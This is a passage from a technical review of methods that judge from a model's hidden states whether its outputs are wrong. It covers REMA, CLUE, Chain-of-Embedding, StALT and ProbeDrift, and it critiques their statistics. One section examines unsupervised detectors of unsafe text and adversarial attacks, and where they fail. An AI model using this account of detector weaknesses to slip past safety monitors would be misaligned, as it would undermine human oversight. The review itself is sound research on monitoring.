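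If a correct output were counted as one of its own nearest neighbours, correct outputs would score lower than wrong ones even if the two groups did not differ. Suppose every output, right or wrong, lies 1.0 from each of its nearest neighbours. A wrong output would score 1.0, but a correct one would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8, giving a relative deviation of 0.25. Ten of the 15 text results fall between 0.21 and 0.28.

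This is an inference from published averages, and only the code could confirm it. If it is right, the gap for Qwen3 on GPQA would almost disappear, with an AUROC near 0.5 rather than 0.79. Most of the gap on AI2D would disappear too. The gaps on the other image tasks are too large to explain this way. For Qwen2.5-VL on VQAv2, for example, the relative deviation would fall from 0.73 to about 0.38. Such an error would not help an operator's detector, because a new output isn't in the reference set.

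### What the labels and the questions contribute

Exact match may also have put many correct answers in the wrong group. The five models scored between 10.3% and 26.4% on the text tasks. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 22.3% on GSM8K. In *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen3 model of the same size solved 80% of the much harder AIME 2024 problems by majority vote over 16 selected attempts. A single attempt would score somewhat lower, and the two versions of the model may differ, but neither plausibly explains such poor results on school maths. More likely, many responses contained the right number along with other text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact match might misclassify nearly correct reasoning.

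If so, part of the distance on these tasks separates answers in the expected format from answers in other formats. A response of just "42" and one that works through the problem before reaching 42 have very different average hidden states, even though both are right. The same could happen with short free-form answers about pictures, where the label depends on whether the model writes "red" or "a red bus".

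A further problem with GPQA is that the five models may have been mostly guessing. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gets about 25% right, and the models scored 20.6% to 26.4%. If so, most of their right answers were lucky guesses, and there is no reason why a lucky guess should differ internally from an unlucky one.

Each model also answered each question only once, so its right and wrong answers come from different questions. Unusual questions may produce unusual hidden states whether or not the model answers them correctly, and models may fail on them more often. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

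Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.598 between accuracy and relative deviation, but call it negative and conclude that errors deviate more on harder tasks. The correlation is positive, and their table shows that errors deviate more on tasks where the model is more accurate. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the image tasks, where accuracy was mostly high, and the text tasks. They explain their conclusion by saying that the region of correct reasoning is narrower on hard tasks, but that would produce the opposite pattern. This is discouraging for an operator, because distance separates errors from correct reasoning least well on the tasks where errors are most common.

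### The classifier test and the divergence points

At each layer, Li and colleagues also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary to separate right from wrong outputs. Accuracy on held-out data generally rose with depth and sometimes came close to perfect, which supports the claim that the hidden states carry information about correctness. But the classifier learned from labelled errors, so it is a correctness probe, and its success doesn't show that distance from the correct outputs is enough to detect errors. Accuracy can also be high just because one class is much larger. On MATH, a classifier that called every Qwen3 output wrong would be 82.6% accurate.

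The divergence points are weaker evidence. For Qwen2.5-VL, only 115 of about 818 wrong answers on AI2D (14%) and 111 of 442 on MathVista (25%) crossed the threshold at any layer, so the rest have no divergence point. The typical location of divergence also depends on the threshold. MathVista errors most often diverged in layers 24 to 31 when the threshold was two standard deviations, but in the first eight layers when it was one.

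Some correct answers must cross the threshold too, and searching over layers makes this more likely. If distances follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of correct answers exceed the mean by two standard deviations at any one layer. If a model had 36 layers that varied independently, 56% would do so in at least one. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true rate lies between 2.3% and 56%. Without knowing that rate, we can't tell how much of the 14% or 25% reflects errors rather than chance.

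REMA also offers little evidence that a single detector would work across many tasks. Each pair of model and task had its own reference set, so Llama's answers about diagrams were compared only with its own correct answers about diagrams. Li and colleagues call the framework unified because it uses the same formula for every pair, but they did not test whether correct answers to one task can serve as the reference for another.

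### CLUE and the change across a reasoning trace

Liang and colleagues also measure distance, but they use examples of failure as well as success. CLUE (Clustering and Experience-based Verification) is for models that write a marked block of reasoning before they answer. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of this block from those at the end, at every layer:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

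The subtraction should remove much of what the hidden states carry about the question itself, and leave what changed during the reasoning. Liang and colleagues average these changes over 10,000 correct traces to get a success centroid, and over 10,000 wrong traces to get a failure centroid. They compare a new trace with each centroid *V* by averaging the distance over all *L* layers:

$$d(\Delta h, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert \Delta h^l - V^l\rVert$$

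CLUE classifies a trace as correct if it is closer to the success centroid than to the failure centroid, for example at distances of 4.1 and 4.6. Liang and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it fits no weights by optimisation, but it depends on 20,000 labelled traces, so it is a correctness probe in terms of the supervision it needs. At a single layer, it also has a flat decision boundary like a linear probe's, made up of the points equally far from the two centroids.

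The traces came from earlier AIME contests and the harder MATH problems, and CLUE's test set was 64 solutions to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The fourth column of the table below gives the accuracy of guessing the same answer for every solution, either "right" or "wrong", whichever is more common.

| Model and contest | Solutions that were correct | CLUE's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing | Wrong solutions that CLUE caught |
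|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 45.0% | 80.9% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 35.0% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 86.4% |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 51.3% |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 70.1% |

CLUE was much better than guessing on the weaker model but barely better on the stronger one. It missed nearly half of Polaris-4B's wrong solutions on the 2024 contest.

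These accuracies pool solutions to different problems, so CLUE could score well by recognising hard problems, on which most solutions fail. Liang and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment by ranking the 64 solutions to the same problem. They ranked them only by distance to the success centroid, so the experiment is also a better test than REMA's of whether closeness to correct reasoning indicates a correct answer.

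On the 2024 contest, the top-ranked solution from Nemotron-1.5B was right on 66.7% of problems, compared with 45.0% for a solution picked at random. A majority vote over all 64 solutions was right on 56.7%, and a vote over the 16 closest to the centroid was right on 70.0%. The contest has 30 problems, so the second vote solved 21 and the first solved 17. The other voting gains on the two contests were two problems or fewer, and Polaris-4B had no gain in 2024.

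CLUE's success depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Two other models had learned mainly by imitating correct solutions, and CLUE's ranking of their solutions did no better than a majority vote, and sometimes worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation gives a model no examples of failure, so it doesn't develop a distinct internal state for being wrong. When they ran the imitation-trained models' solutions through the other two models and used the hidden states from those models instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points in each case, which amounts to one more problem solved. The explanation remains speculative because the comparison covers only two models of each type.

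The results were weaker outside mathematics. With the centroids from maths problems, the top-ranked GPQA answer from Polaris-4B was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an answer picked at random. The other two models gained 4.6 and 1.7 percentage points over random choice. Liang and colleagues then built new centroids from WebInstruct-verified, a collection of questions on subjects such as physics, law and finance. CLUE was 60.4% accurate on answers from Nemotron-1.5B and 59.2% on those from Polaris-4B, while GPT-4o, judging without the reference answers, was 54.0% and 48.1% accurate. However, if the counts listed with these results are the numbers of right and wrong answers, calling every answer wrong would have been 68% accurate for Nemotron-1.5B and 56% for Polaris-4B.

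This suggests that the clear separation in contest maths is partly due to the nature of contest maths itself. Its problems have short answers that a program can check, and its solutions are more alike than a legal argument and a physics derivation are. A later version of the work, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), limits the method to tasks with a reliable signal of success or failure.

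### Detectors fitted to trusted data

One-class detectors have done better at finding unsafe text than at finding mistakes. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted several of these detectors to about 206,000 harmless examples per model, using the hidden state at the end of the model's response. They tested whether the detectors would flag hateful language, adversarial attacks and requests for harmful content, which were all absent from the fitting data.

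One of their detectors first rewrites each hidden state as a longer list of 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active at once. It groups the harmless examples into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and measures a new example's distance to the nearest cluster centre. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best one-class detector for each model had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99.

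The difference is larger at a threshold an operator might choose, one that flags 5% of harmless examples. At that threshold, the best one-class detectors caught 46% to 73% of the unsafe examples, while the supervised probe caught 91% to 96%. Even so, a detector that catches half of the attacks without being trained on any could be useful, especially against new kinds of attack.

Its main weakness is that it responds to any unfamiliar text. In the hospital, for example, it might flag a correct summary because the trial concerns a rare disease. Chen and colleagues added harmless examples from two sources that the detectors had not seen, and the clustering detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of the models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector rated the unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than much of the unsafe text. Adjusting the scores within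 each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the AUROC to 0.96 or more. But this adjustment requires examples of unsafe text, so the method loses the advantage of working without them.

Correctness should be harder to detect this way. A request for instructions to build a weapon differs from an ordinary question in subject and vocabulary, both of which strongly affect the hidden states. A correct summary and an incorrect one can differ only in a single number, such as a total of 212 versus 222. Results on truth and faulty reasoning are less consistent than those on safety, but no one has run the same one-class detectors on safety and correctness under matched conditions, so it is unknown how much harder correctness is to detect.

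In an early attempt, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used only true statements about cities as their reference. For each number in a hidden state, they ranked a new statement's value among those of the reference statements. If the new statements are also true, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about 5% of them in the most extreme 5%. Their method searches a batch for the group of statements and hidden-state coordinates with the greatest excess of extreme values. For *N* values, of which *n* fall in the most extreme fraction *α*, the score is

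$$\frac{|n - \alpha N|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

Among 1,000 values, for instance, chance would put 50 in the most extreme 5%. If 90 fall there, the score is 5.8.

Rateike and colleagues tested this on batches of 800 statements, 10% of them false. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, 45% of the statements that the one-class method flagged were false, and it found 61% of the false ones. A classifier trained on labelled statements about other topics found more of them (74%), but only 33% of the statements it flagged were false. On BERT, an older and smaller model, neither approach was much better than flagging statements at random. The comparison favours the one-class method because its reference statements came from the same topic as the test. The test also used short prepared sentences such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya", which differ greatly from a model's own reasoning.

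Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to detecting bad reasoning. They trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained names from one set and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained names from another. They fitted their detectors to trusted examples, which were easy questions with names from the first set, and tested them on hard questions with new names from both sets. One detector used Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where the trusted examples vary little. If the trusted examples typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a departure of 3 units is unremarkable in the first direction but large in the second.

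Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic, but none worked on every task in both models. On Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROCs on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. On Mistral 7B, the best detector averaged 0.936, but it had also seen the test questions without their labels. An earlier version of the experiment used only one name of each kind, and detection was easier on nearly every task. Johnston and colleagues suspect the detectors had been picking up the name.

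The faulty rule sometimes gives the same answer as correct reasoning. On Mistral, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.964 when the two answers differed and 0.926 when they matched. On Llama, the best detector did slightly better when they matched (0.806 against 0.766). The detectors apparently respond to the model working in an unusual way, whether or not its answer is wrong. This could help an operator who wants to know when a model is right for bad reasons, but it produces false alarms for one who only wants to find wrong answers. The detectors would also miss errors a model makes while working in its usual way.

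### Wrong steps resemble right ones

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined how much the hidden states change when a step goes wrong. They divided reasoning traces into steps of eight kinds, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the steps, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of a sample. Jeong and colleagues then trained probes to recognise each kind of step, using only traces that ended in a correct answer.

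They applied these probes, unchanged, to traces in which Qwen3-8B reached a wrong answer. The probes recognised the kind of step with an average AUROC of 0.955 on steps with an explicit error, such as a bad sum or a misapplied theorem, and 0.971 on error-free steps of the same kinds from the same traces. Errors made deduction and arithmetic steps somewhat harder to recognise but made little difference for recall steps. Each kind had at most 30 erroneous steps, so the results for individual kinds are imprecise.

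An incorrect deduction still looks like a deduction in the model's hidden states. This doesn't refute REMA's hypothesis, because the probes use only the few directions that best separate the kinds of step, and errors could show up in others. But it points to a problem for any detector that measures overall distance, because much of the distance between two steps may reflect what kind of steps they are rather than whether they are correct. Such a detector could miss a wrong sum that lies among hundreds of correct ones, and flag a correct but unusual deduction because it lies far from everything in the reference set.

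One possible remedy is to compare each step only with correct steps of the same kind, such as sums or deductions. A person or another model would have to label the kind of each step, but not the kind of error. Jeong and colleagues leave failure detection with their probes to future work.

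## Can the path of the hidden states reveal an error when no answers are labelled?

REMA and other one-class detectors still need a set of checked answers, while a label-free score uses only the response being scored. A response's hidden states trace a path as they change from layer to layer, and that path may look different when the answer is wrong.

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula. It starts from an analogy with human psychology, where people tend to reach correct answers by slow deliberation and wrong ones by quick intuition. The analogy is loose, but it leads to a testable prediction that the hidden states should follow different paths through the layers for right and wrong answers.

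### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang and colleagues mean-pool a response's hidden states at each layer. This gives a chain of vectors from *h*₀, which represents the tokens before the first layer, to *h_L*, the output of the last. For each move from one layer to the next, they measure the distance *M* and the angle *A* between the two vectors:

$$M(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert, \qquad A(h_l,h_{l+1}) = \arccos\left(\frac{h_{l+1}\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}\right)$$

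The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, divides each distance and angle by its value between the two ends of the chain. It then subtracts the angles from the distances and averages the result:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score is meant to indicate a correct answer. Long detours raise it and large changes of direction lower it.

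The other score, CoE-C, treats each move as an arrow of length *M* pointing at angle *A*. It averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_l M_l\cos A_l\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_l M_l\sin A_l\Big)^2}$$

Here *M_l* and *A_l* are the distance and angle for the move from layer *l* to the next. Suppose a model has three layers and hidden states of only two numbers, and two responses start and end at the same points:

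| | Wide path | Narrow path |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1,0), (3,0), (3,3), (0,3) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,3) |
| Distances | 2, 3, 3 | 1.41, 1, 2.24 |
| Angles | 0°, 45°, 45° | 90°, 45°, 45° |
| CoE-R | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| CoE-C | 2.52 | 1.45 |

The two ends are 3.16 apart, at an angle of 90 degrees. The distances on the wide path add up to 8 and the angles to 90 degrees, so its CoE-R is (8/3.16 − 90/90)/3, or 0.51. The wide path is more likely to be correct by both scores.

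CoE-C treats angles differently from CoE-R. Arrows that point in the same direction don't cancel, whatever the direction, so three moves at 10 degrees get the same CoE-C as three moves of the same lengths at 60 degrees. The score falls when the angles differ from one another. Wang and colleagues argue that, in practice, a larger angle nearly always lowers CoE-C as well. But distance seems to account for most of CoE-C's performance. On three of the four models in their comparison, distance alone came within 0.03 of CoE-C's AUROC in every domain.

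### How well it predicts correctness

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six datasets in four domains. They compared the scores with ten other methods that need no labels, including entropy, repeated sampling and asking the model how confident it is. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of the ten other methods |
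|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The scores beat the alternatives by a fair margin, and computing one takes about a millisecond once the model has answered. Their accuracy is still modest. An AUROC of 0.64 means that when a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one gets the better score more than a third of the time.

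The averages also obscure CoE-R's failure on maths answers from Qwen1.5-7B, where it scored 0.384 and so usually ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. Distance alone scored 0.749 on the same answers, which suggests that adding the angle term caused the reversal. CoE-C was more robust and scored 0.772.

Wang and colleagues also used Llama3-8B to compare the scores with two probes trained to detect factual errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the better probe scored 0.835 and CoE-C scored 0.747. On three maths and science datasets, both probes were near chance, at 0.44 to 0.51, while CoE-C scored 0.60 to 0.75. A fixed formula is appealing here because it has no training topic to overfit. But the probes were trained only on factual errors, so the comparison doesn't show how well a correctness probe trained on several kinds of task would have done.

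### Newer scores for reasoning models

Chain-of-Embedding averages over all the tokens of a response. This hides much of how the hidden states change when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, backtracks and changes its approach, so several later methods measure change along the trace. *CoRE* (2025) measures the length and angle between successive reasoning steps and treats near-repeating patterns as a sign that the model is repeating its reasoning without making progress. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) measures, among other things, how far the hidden states move overall between the start and the end of the reasoning.

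*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Bi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also measures change across layers but adds a second-order term. First-order change is the move from one layer to the next, and second-order change is the difference between successive moves. On the wide path above, the first two moves are (2,0) and (0,3), so the second-order change between them is (−2,3). A path that moves steadily in one direction has large first-order change and small second-order change, while a path that keeps changing direction has a lot of both.

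Their method, GeoR, then corrects for the difficulty of the question. It scales the geometric measure by a cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the text. This addresses a problem that also affected REMA, in which hard questions are mistaken for wrong answers. Bi and colleagues tested GeoR on eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks and report that it consistently had a higher AUROC than the best existing methods. Because the correction uses the model's uncertainty, part of any gain could come from that uncertainty rather than from the shape of the path. Comparing the score with and without the correction would separate the two effects.

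StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition) measures change over both tokens and layers. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, define two distances for token *t* at layer *l*:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]=\lVert h_t^l-h_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]=\lVert h_t^l-h_t^{l-1}\rVert$$

One is the change since the previous token at the same layer, and the other is the change since the previous layer at the same token. StALT averages the change between tokens, giving most weight to the layers where the token's hidden state is changing fastest:

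$$w_{t,l}=\frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,l]/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau}}, \qquad s_t=\sum_l w_{t,l}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,l]$$

*s_t* is the weighted change at token *t*, and StALT is the mean of *s_t* over every token after the first. The constant *τ*, normally 1, controls how much more weight the fast-changing layers get. Suppose three layers at one token have layer changes of 1, 2 and 4 and token changes of 5, 6 and 10. The weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and the weighted change is 9.3, compared with a plain average of 7. Because the weights are exponential, a layer whose layer change is 5 units larger than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so a single layer can dominate the score.

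Furuya and Tanimura tested StALT on five reasoning models and two models that do not specialise in extended reasoning (the last two in the table). A higher StALT is supposed to indicate a correct answer. They also tested Chain-of-Embedding and response length, treating shorter responses as more likely to be correct. The table gives AUROC on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and on the hardest part of GPQA.

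| Model | StALT, maths | Length, maths | CoE-R, maths | StALT, GPQA | Length, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
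| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

StALT works reasonably well on the Qwen3 models, the family in which Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern. It is weaker on gpt-oss-20b and close to chance on the two models where it performs worst. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between correct and incorrect responses was large in mathematics and physics but small in history and law.

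Response length in tokens predicted correctness about as well as StALT. For the two reasoning models outside the Qwen3 family, length had a higher AUROC than StALT on both datasets in the table and on school maths. StALT does capture something besides length, though. When Furuya and Tanimura sorted Qwen3-4B's maths responses by length, the score still predicted correctness among responses of similar length.

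### Where correct and incorrect solutions diverge

Chain-of-Embedding and StALT each reduce a whole response to one number. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at when the paths of correct and incorrect responses separate. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems in numbered steps and recorded the final layer's hidden state just before each new step, and again just before the answer. They then measured how far the hidden state moved between these points.

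| Move | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| From step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| From the second-last step to the last | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| From the last step to the answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Right and wrong solutions start out alike and differ by about 12% in the final move. As with StALT, the correct ones move further.

Sun and colleagues used correctness labels both to compute the averages and to train a logistic regression to predict whether a solution was correct. With features from the late steps, the regression had an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. With the move from step 1 to step 2, it averaged 0.63. The hidden state just before the answer averaged 0.81 on its own, so the path contributed little to the late result. The model has done nearly all its work by the time it reaches that state, so the classifier may depend more on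 the finished answer than on the reasoning process.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) found a much earlier signal. Its logistic regression, also trained on labelled responses, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 across three models using only the first fifth of each response. Using the whole response raised this only to between 0.85 and 0.90. However, the study had only 86 questions with three responses to each, and for most questions the three responses were all right or all wrong. A classifier that only recognised hard questions would therefore do well from the first tokens.

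### How label-free are the scores?

Computing Chain-of-Embedding or StALT for a new response requires no labels, but labelled answers helped shape both formulas. Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers from Qwen2-7B to decide whether each feature should raise or lower the score, using four datasets that later appeared in their evaluation. Longer distances were associated with correct answers and larger angles with incorrect ones, so CoE-R adds the distances and subtracts the angles. Furuya and Tanimura likewise compared correct and incorrect runs of Qwen3-0.6B before designing StALT. They also tried reversing the weighting of the two kinds of change and found that it generally worked less well, a judgement that requires labelled answers.

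These choices probably did little to inflate the published results. Choosing the direction of two features uses far less information than fitting thousands of probe weights, and both groups later tested models they had not used when designing their methods. The greater risk is that the chosen direction is wrong for a new model.

In Furuya and Tanimura's maths tests, Chain-of-Embedding's CoE-R score tended to favour wrong answers on four of the five reasoning models, with results between 0.29 and 0.43. A reversed sign in the code can't explain this, because the same score worked as intended on the other three models. For Qwen3-8B, reversing the score would change 0.29 into a respectable 0.71, but only someone with labelled answers would know to do it. StALT has had less independent testing and could reverse in the same way.

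Even a familiar measure such as perplexity can be given the wrong sign, as seems to have happened in Furuya and Tanimura's results. For Qwen3-4B, low entropy predicted correct maths answers with an AUROC of 0.64, while low perplexity scored 0.36. Both measure how uncertain the model is about its next token, so they normally rise and fall together. Yet their AUROCs add up to 1 for this model and nearly 1 for most of the others, which is what we would expect if the sign of the perplexity score were reversed.

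The choice of layer raises a similar problem. Sun and colleagues found their peak of 0.87 by comparing results across layers on test problems. StALT picks its layers by formula and Chain-of-Embedding uses them all, so neither has a layer to tune.

A small labelled sample would help an operator avoid the worst outcome, which is reading the score in the wrong direction. If the hospital checked 20 correct and 20 incorrect summaries, the chance of the sample suggesting the wrong direction would be about 1% for a score with a true AUROC of 0.7, and about 13% for one with a true AUROC of 0.6. The hospital would also need labelled summaries to set a threshold, since a StALT of 9.3 doesn't by itself show whether a summary is likely to be wrong. This is far less labelling than a probe needs, but it would have to be repeated for each new model and perhaps for each kind of task.

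### Mistakes that look like normal computation

All these scores measure how a model reaches an answer, but a model can reach a wrong answer in an ordinary way, for instance by recalling a falsehood it learned in training. The scores may therefore detect unusual or unsettled computation but miss systematic mistakes.

The objection applies most directly to methods that equate errors with disorder. Bi and colleagues contrast the coherent path of correct reasoning with the chaotic path of errors. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) measures how far a reasoning trace travels and how sharply its path curves, and interprets small changes in curvature as stable thinking. A confident mistake with a smooth path would pass these tests. GeoR's correction for difficulty seems unlikely to help, because a question that a model answers confidently but wrongly need not be difficult for it.

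StALT assumes the opposite and gives a higher score to responses in which the hidden states move more. It could therefore flag a falsehood that the model recalls with little movement, but it would give an equally low score to a truth recalled that way. It could also approve a mistake that involves a lot of movement. If the hospital's model confuses the treatment group with the control group and then reasons carefully through ten calculations, the movement during those calculations would raise the score. Chain-of-Embedding is vulnerable to the errors of both approaches, since it treats a long path as a good sign and large changes of angle as a bad one.

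Two of Furuya and Tanimura's experiments suggest that StALT tracks effort more closely than correctness. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of maths problems and then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly during training while StALT fell steadily, presumably because the model was remembering solutions instead of working them out. In the other, they put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Accuracy rose as they included more of the solution, but StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses. They limit their claim accordingly, describing StALT as a signal of internal reasoning and not a generic proxy for correctness. That fits its weak results in history and law, where a model can often answer from memory.

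*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's hidden state from turn to turn in long conversations, some involving tools. In all six combinations of model and task, the hidden state tended to reverse direction more sharply in failed conversations than in successful ones. It also spread out less as failed conversations went on, although this difference was not statistically significant for the two airline-booking combinations. The paper interprets the smaller spread as premature convergence. If so, a score that rewards settling would count a symptom of failure as evidence of success.

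### An agent can settle on the wrong answer

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested more directly whether settled computation means correct computation. They had Llama-3.1-70B search for documents to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, some of which require combining facts from several sources. It attempted each question ten times, in steps that each consisted of a thought, an action and an observation. At a given step, Mehta and Datta took the last token's hidden state from each of the *n* attempts and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

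$$\text{Sim}=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

A value near 1 means that the attempts have reached nearly the same internal state, a condition called commitment. This measure compares several attempts, whereas Chain-of-Embedding and StALT each score one response, so it tests the objection by analogy. It needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

The similarity of hidden states at the fourth step predicted how consistently the agent would behave. Questions with more similar states had less variation in the number of steps per attempt, with a correlation of −0.35. A monitor trained on this kind of similarity from three partial attempts could distinguish the most consistent fifth of questions from the least consistent fifth with an AUROC of 0.81, or 0.97 with ten attempts. Two other models showed the same relationship, though it was strongest at different layers.

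The measure did not identify wrong answers. On 62 questions, the agent was right in at least 80% of attempts, and the average similarity was 0.903. On another 21, it was right in at most 20% of attempts but gave the same answer in at least 60%. The average similarity for these was 0.932, so the agent's internal states were, if anything, slightly more alike when it was consistently wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 21 questions in the second group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The number of steps also varied more in that group, which means the agent's answers were more consistent than its ways of reaching them.

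Mehta and Datta also trained linear probes to predict whether an attempt was correct, and these had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.56. The small dataset weakens this as evidence that the hidden states don't encode correctness. The agent got 64 of the 100 questions right every time and 23 wrong every time, so only 13 had both correct and incorrect attempts. A hundred questions is also a small sample for learning what separates questions the agent can answer from those it can't.

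Even as a measure of settling, similarity partly reflects what the agent has read. When the agent finds the same documents on different attempts, its hidden states and behaviour are also similar. The overlap between the texts predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. The link between similarity and consistency disappeared after controlling for this overlap. There was also no link on the harder half of the questions.

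Finally, Mehta and Datta told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy. Similarity rose from 0.922 to 0.995, and the number of steps varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% for the neutral instruction and 92.3% for no instruction. Telling the agent to commit did not make it more accurate, and Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt as a general remedy because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. They suggest using similarity to decide which questions need more attempts or more evidence, and using a separate check to judge whether the answers are correct.

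## Do general detectors work on tasks they were not built on?

A correctness probe is the obvious candidate for such a check. The hospital would like to train one on questions with known answers, such as trivia, and use it on trial summaries that nobody has marked. Some researchers report that these probes carry over well to new data, but others report that they fail as soon as the questions change.

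Stacey and colleagues built a test called ProbeDrift to compare probes under the same conditions. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the five training settings described in the first section.

### ProbeDrift's main result

In the main experiments, every probe had 1,800 training examples, and only the source of those examples changed. Three of the test datasets have short answers, about two words on average: SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (questions in a conversation). The other three have long answers, about 37 words on average: PubmedQA (biomedical research questions) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail.

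The simplest strong probe was SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, applied to the middle layer and averaged over the response. The table compares its PRR on the short answers with that of sequence probability.

| Training data | Probe, Llama | Sequence probability, Llama | Probe, Gemma | Sequence probability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 examples from the test dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
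| 200 from each of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 1,800 medical questions | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 600 from each of three sets of summaries | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1,800 summaries of dialogues | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Sequence probability has the same score in every row because it involves no training. On Llama, the probe beats it only when trained on data from the test dataset. When trained on nine other datasets, six of which also consist of questions, the probe keeps 73% of its original score. When trained only on summaries, it keeps about half. On Gemma, the probe never beats sequence probability.

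The other methods did no better. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven probes and hybrids on two models in four settings with unfamiliar data, comparing each with sequence probability on short answers. A method beat sequence probability in only one of the 88 comparisons, by 0.59 to 0.57, and it was a hybrid that uses sequence probability as one of its inputs.

The finding that probes almost never beat sequence probability applies only to short answers. On long answers, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, so a probe could beat it and still be useless. SAPLMA scored 0.32 on both models when trained on data from the test dataset, but between −0.05 and 0.12 when trained on any other data. No method scored above 0.12 in any of the four unfamiliar settings.

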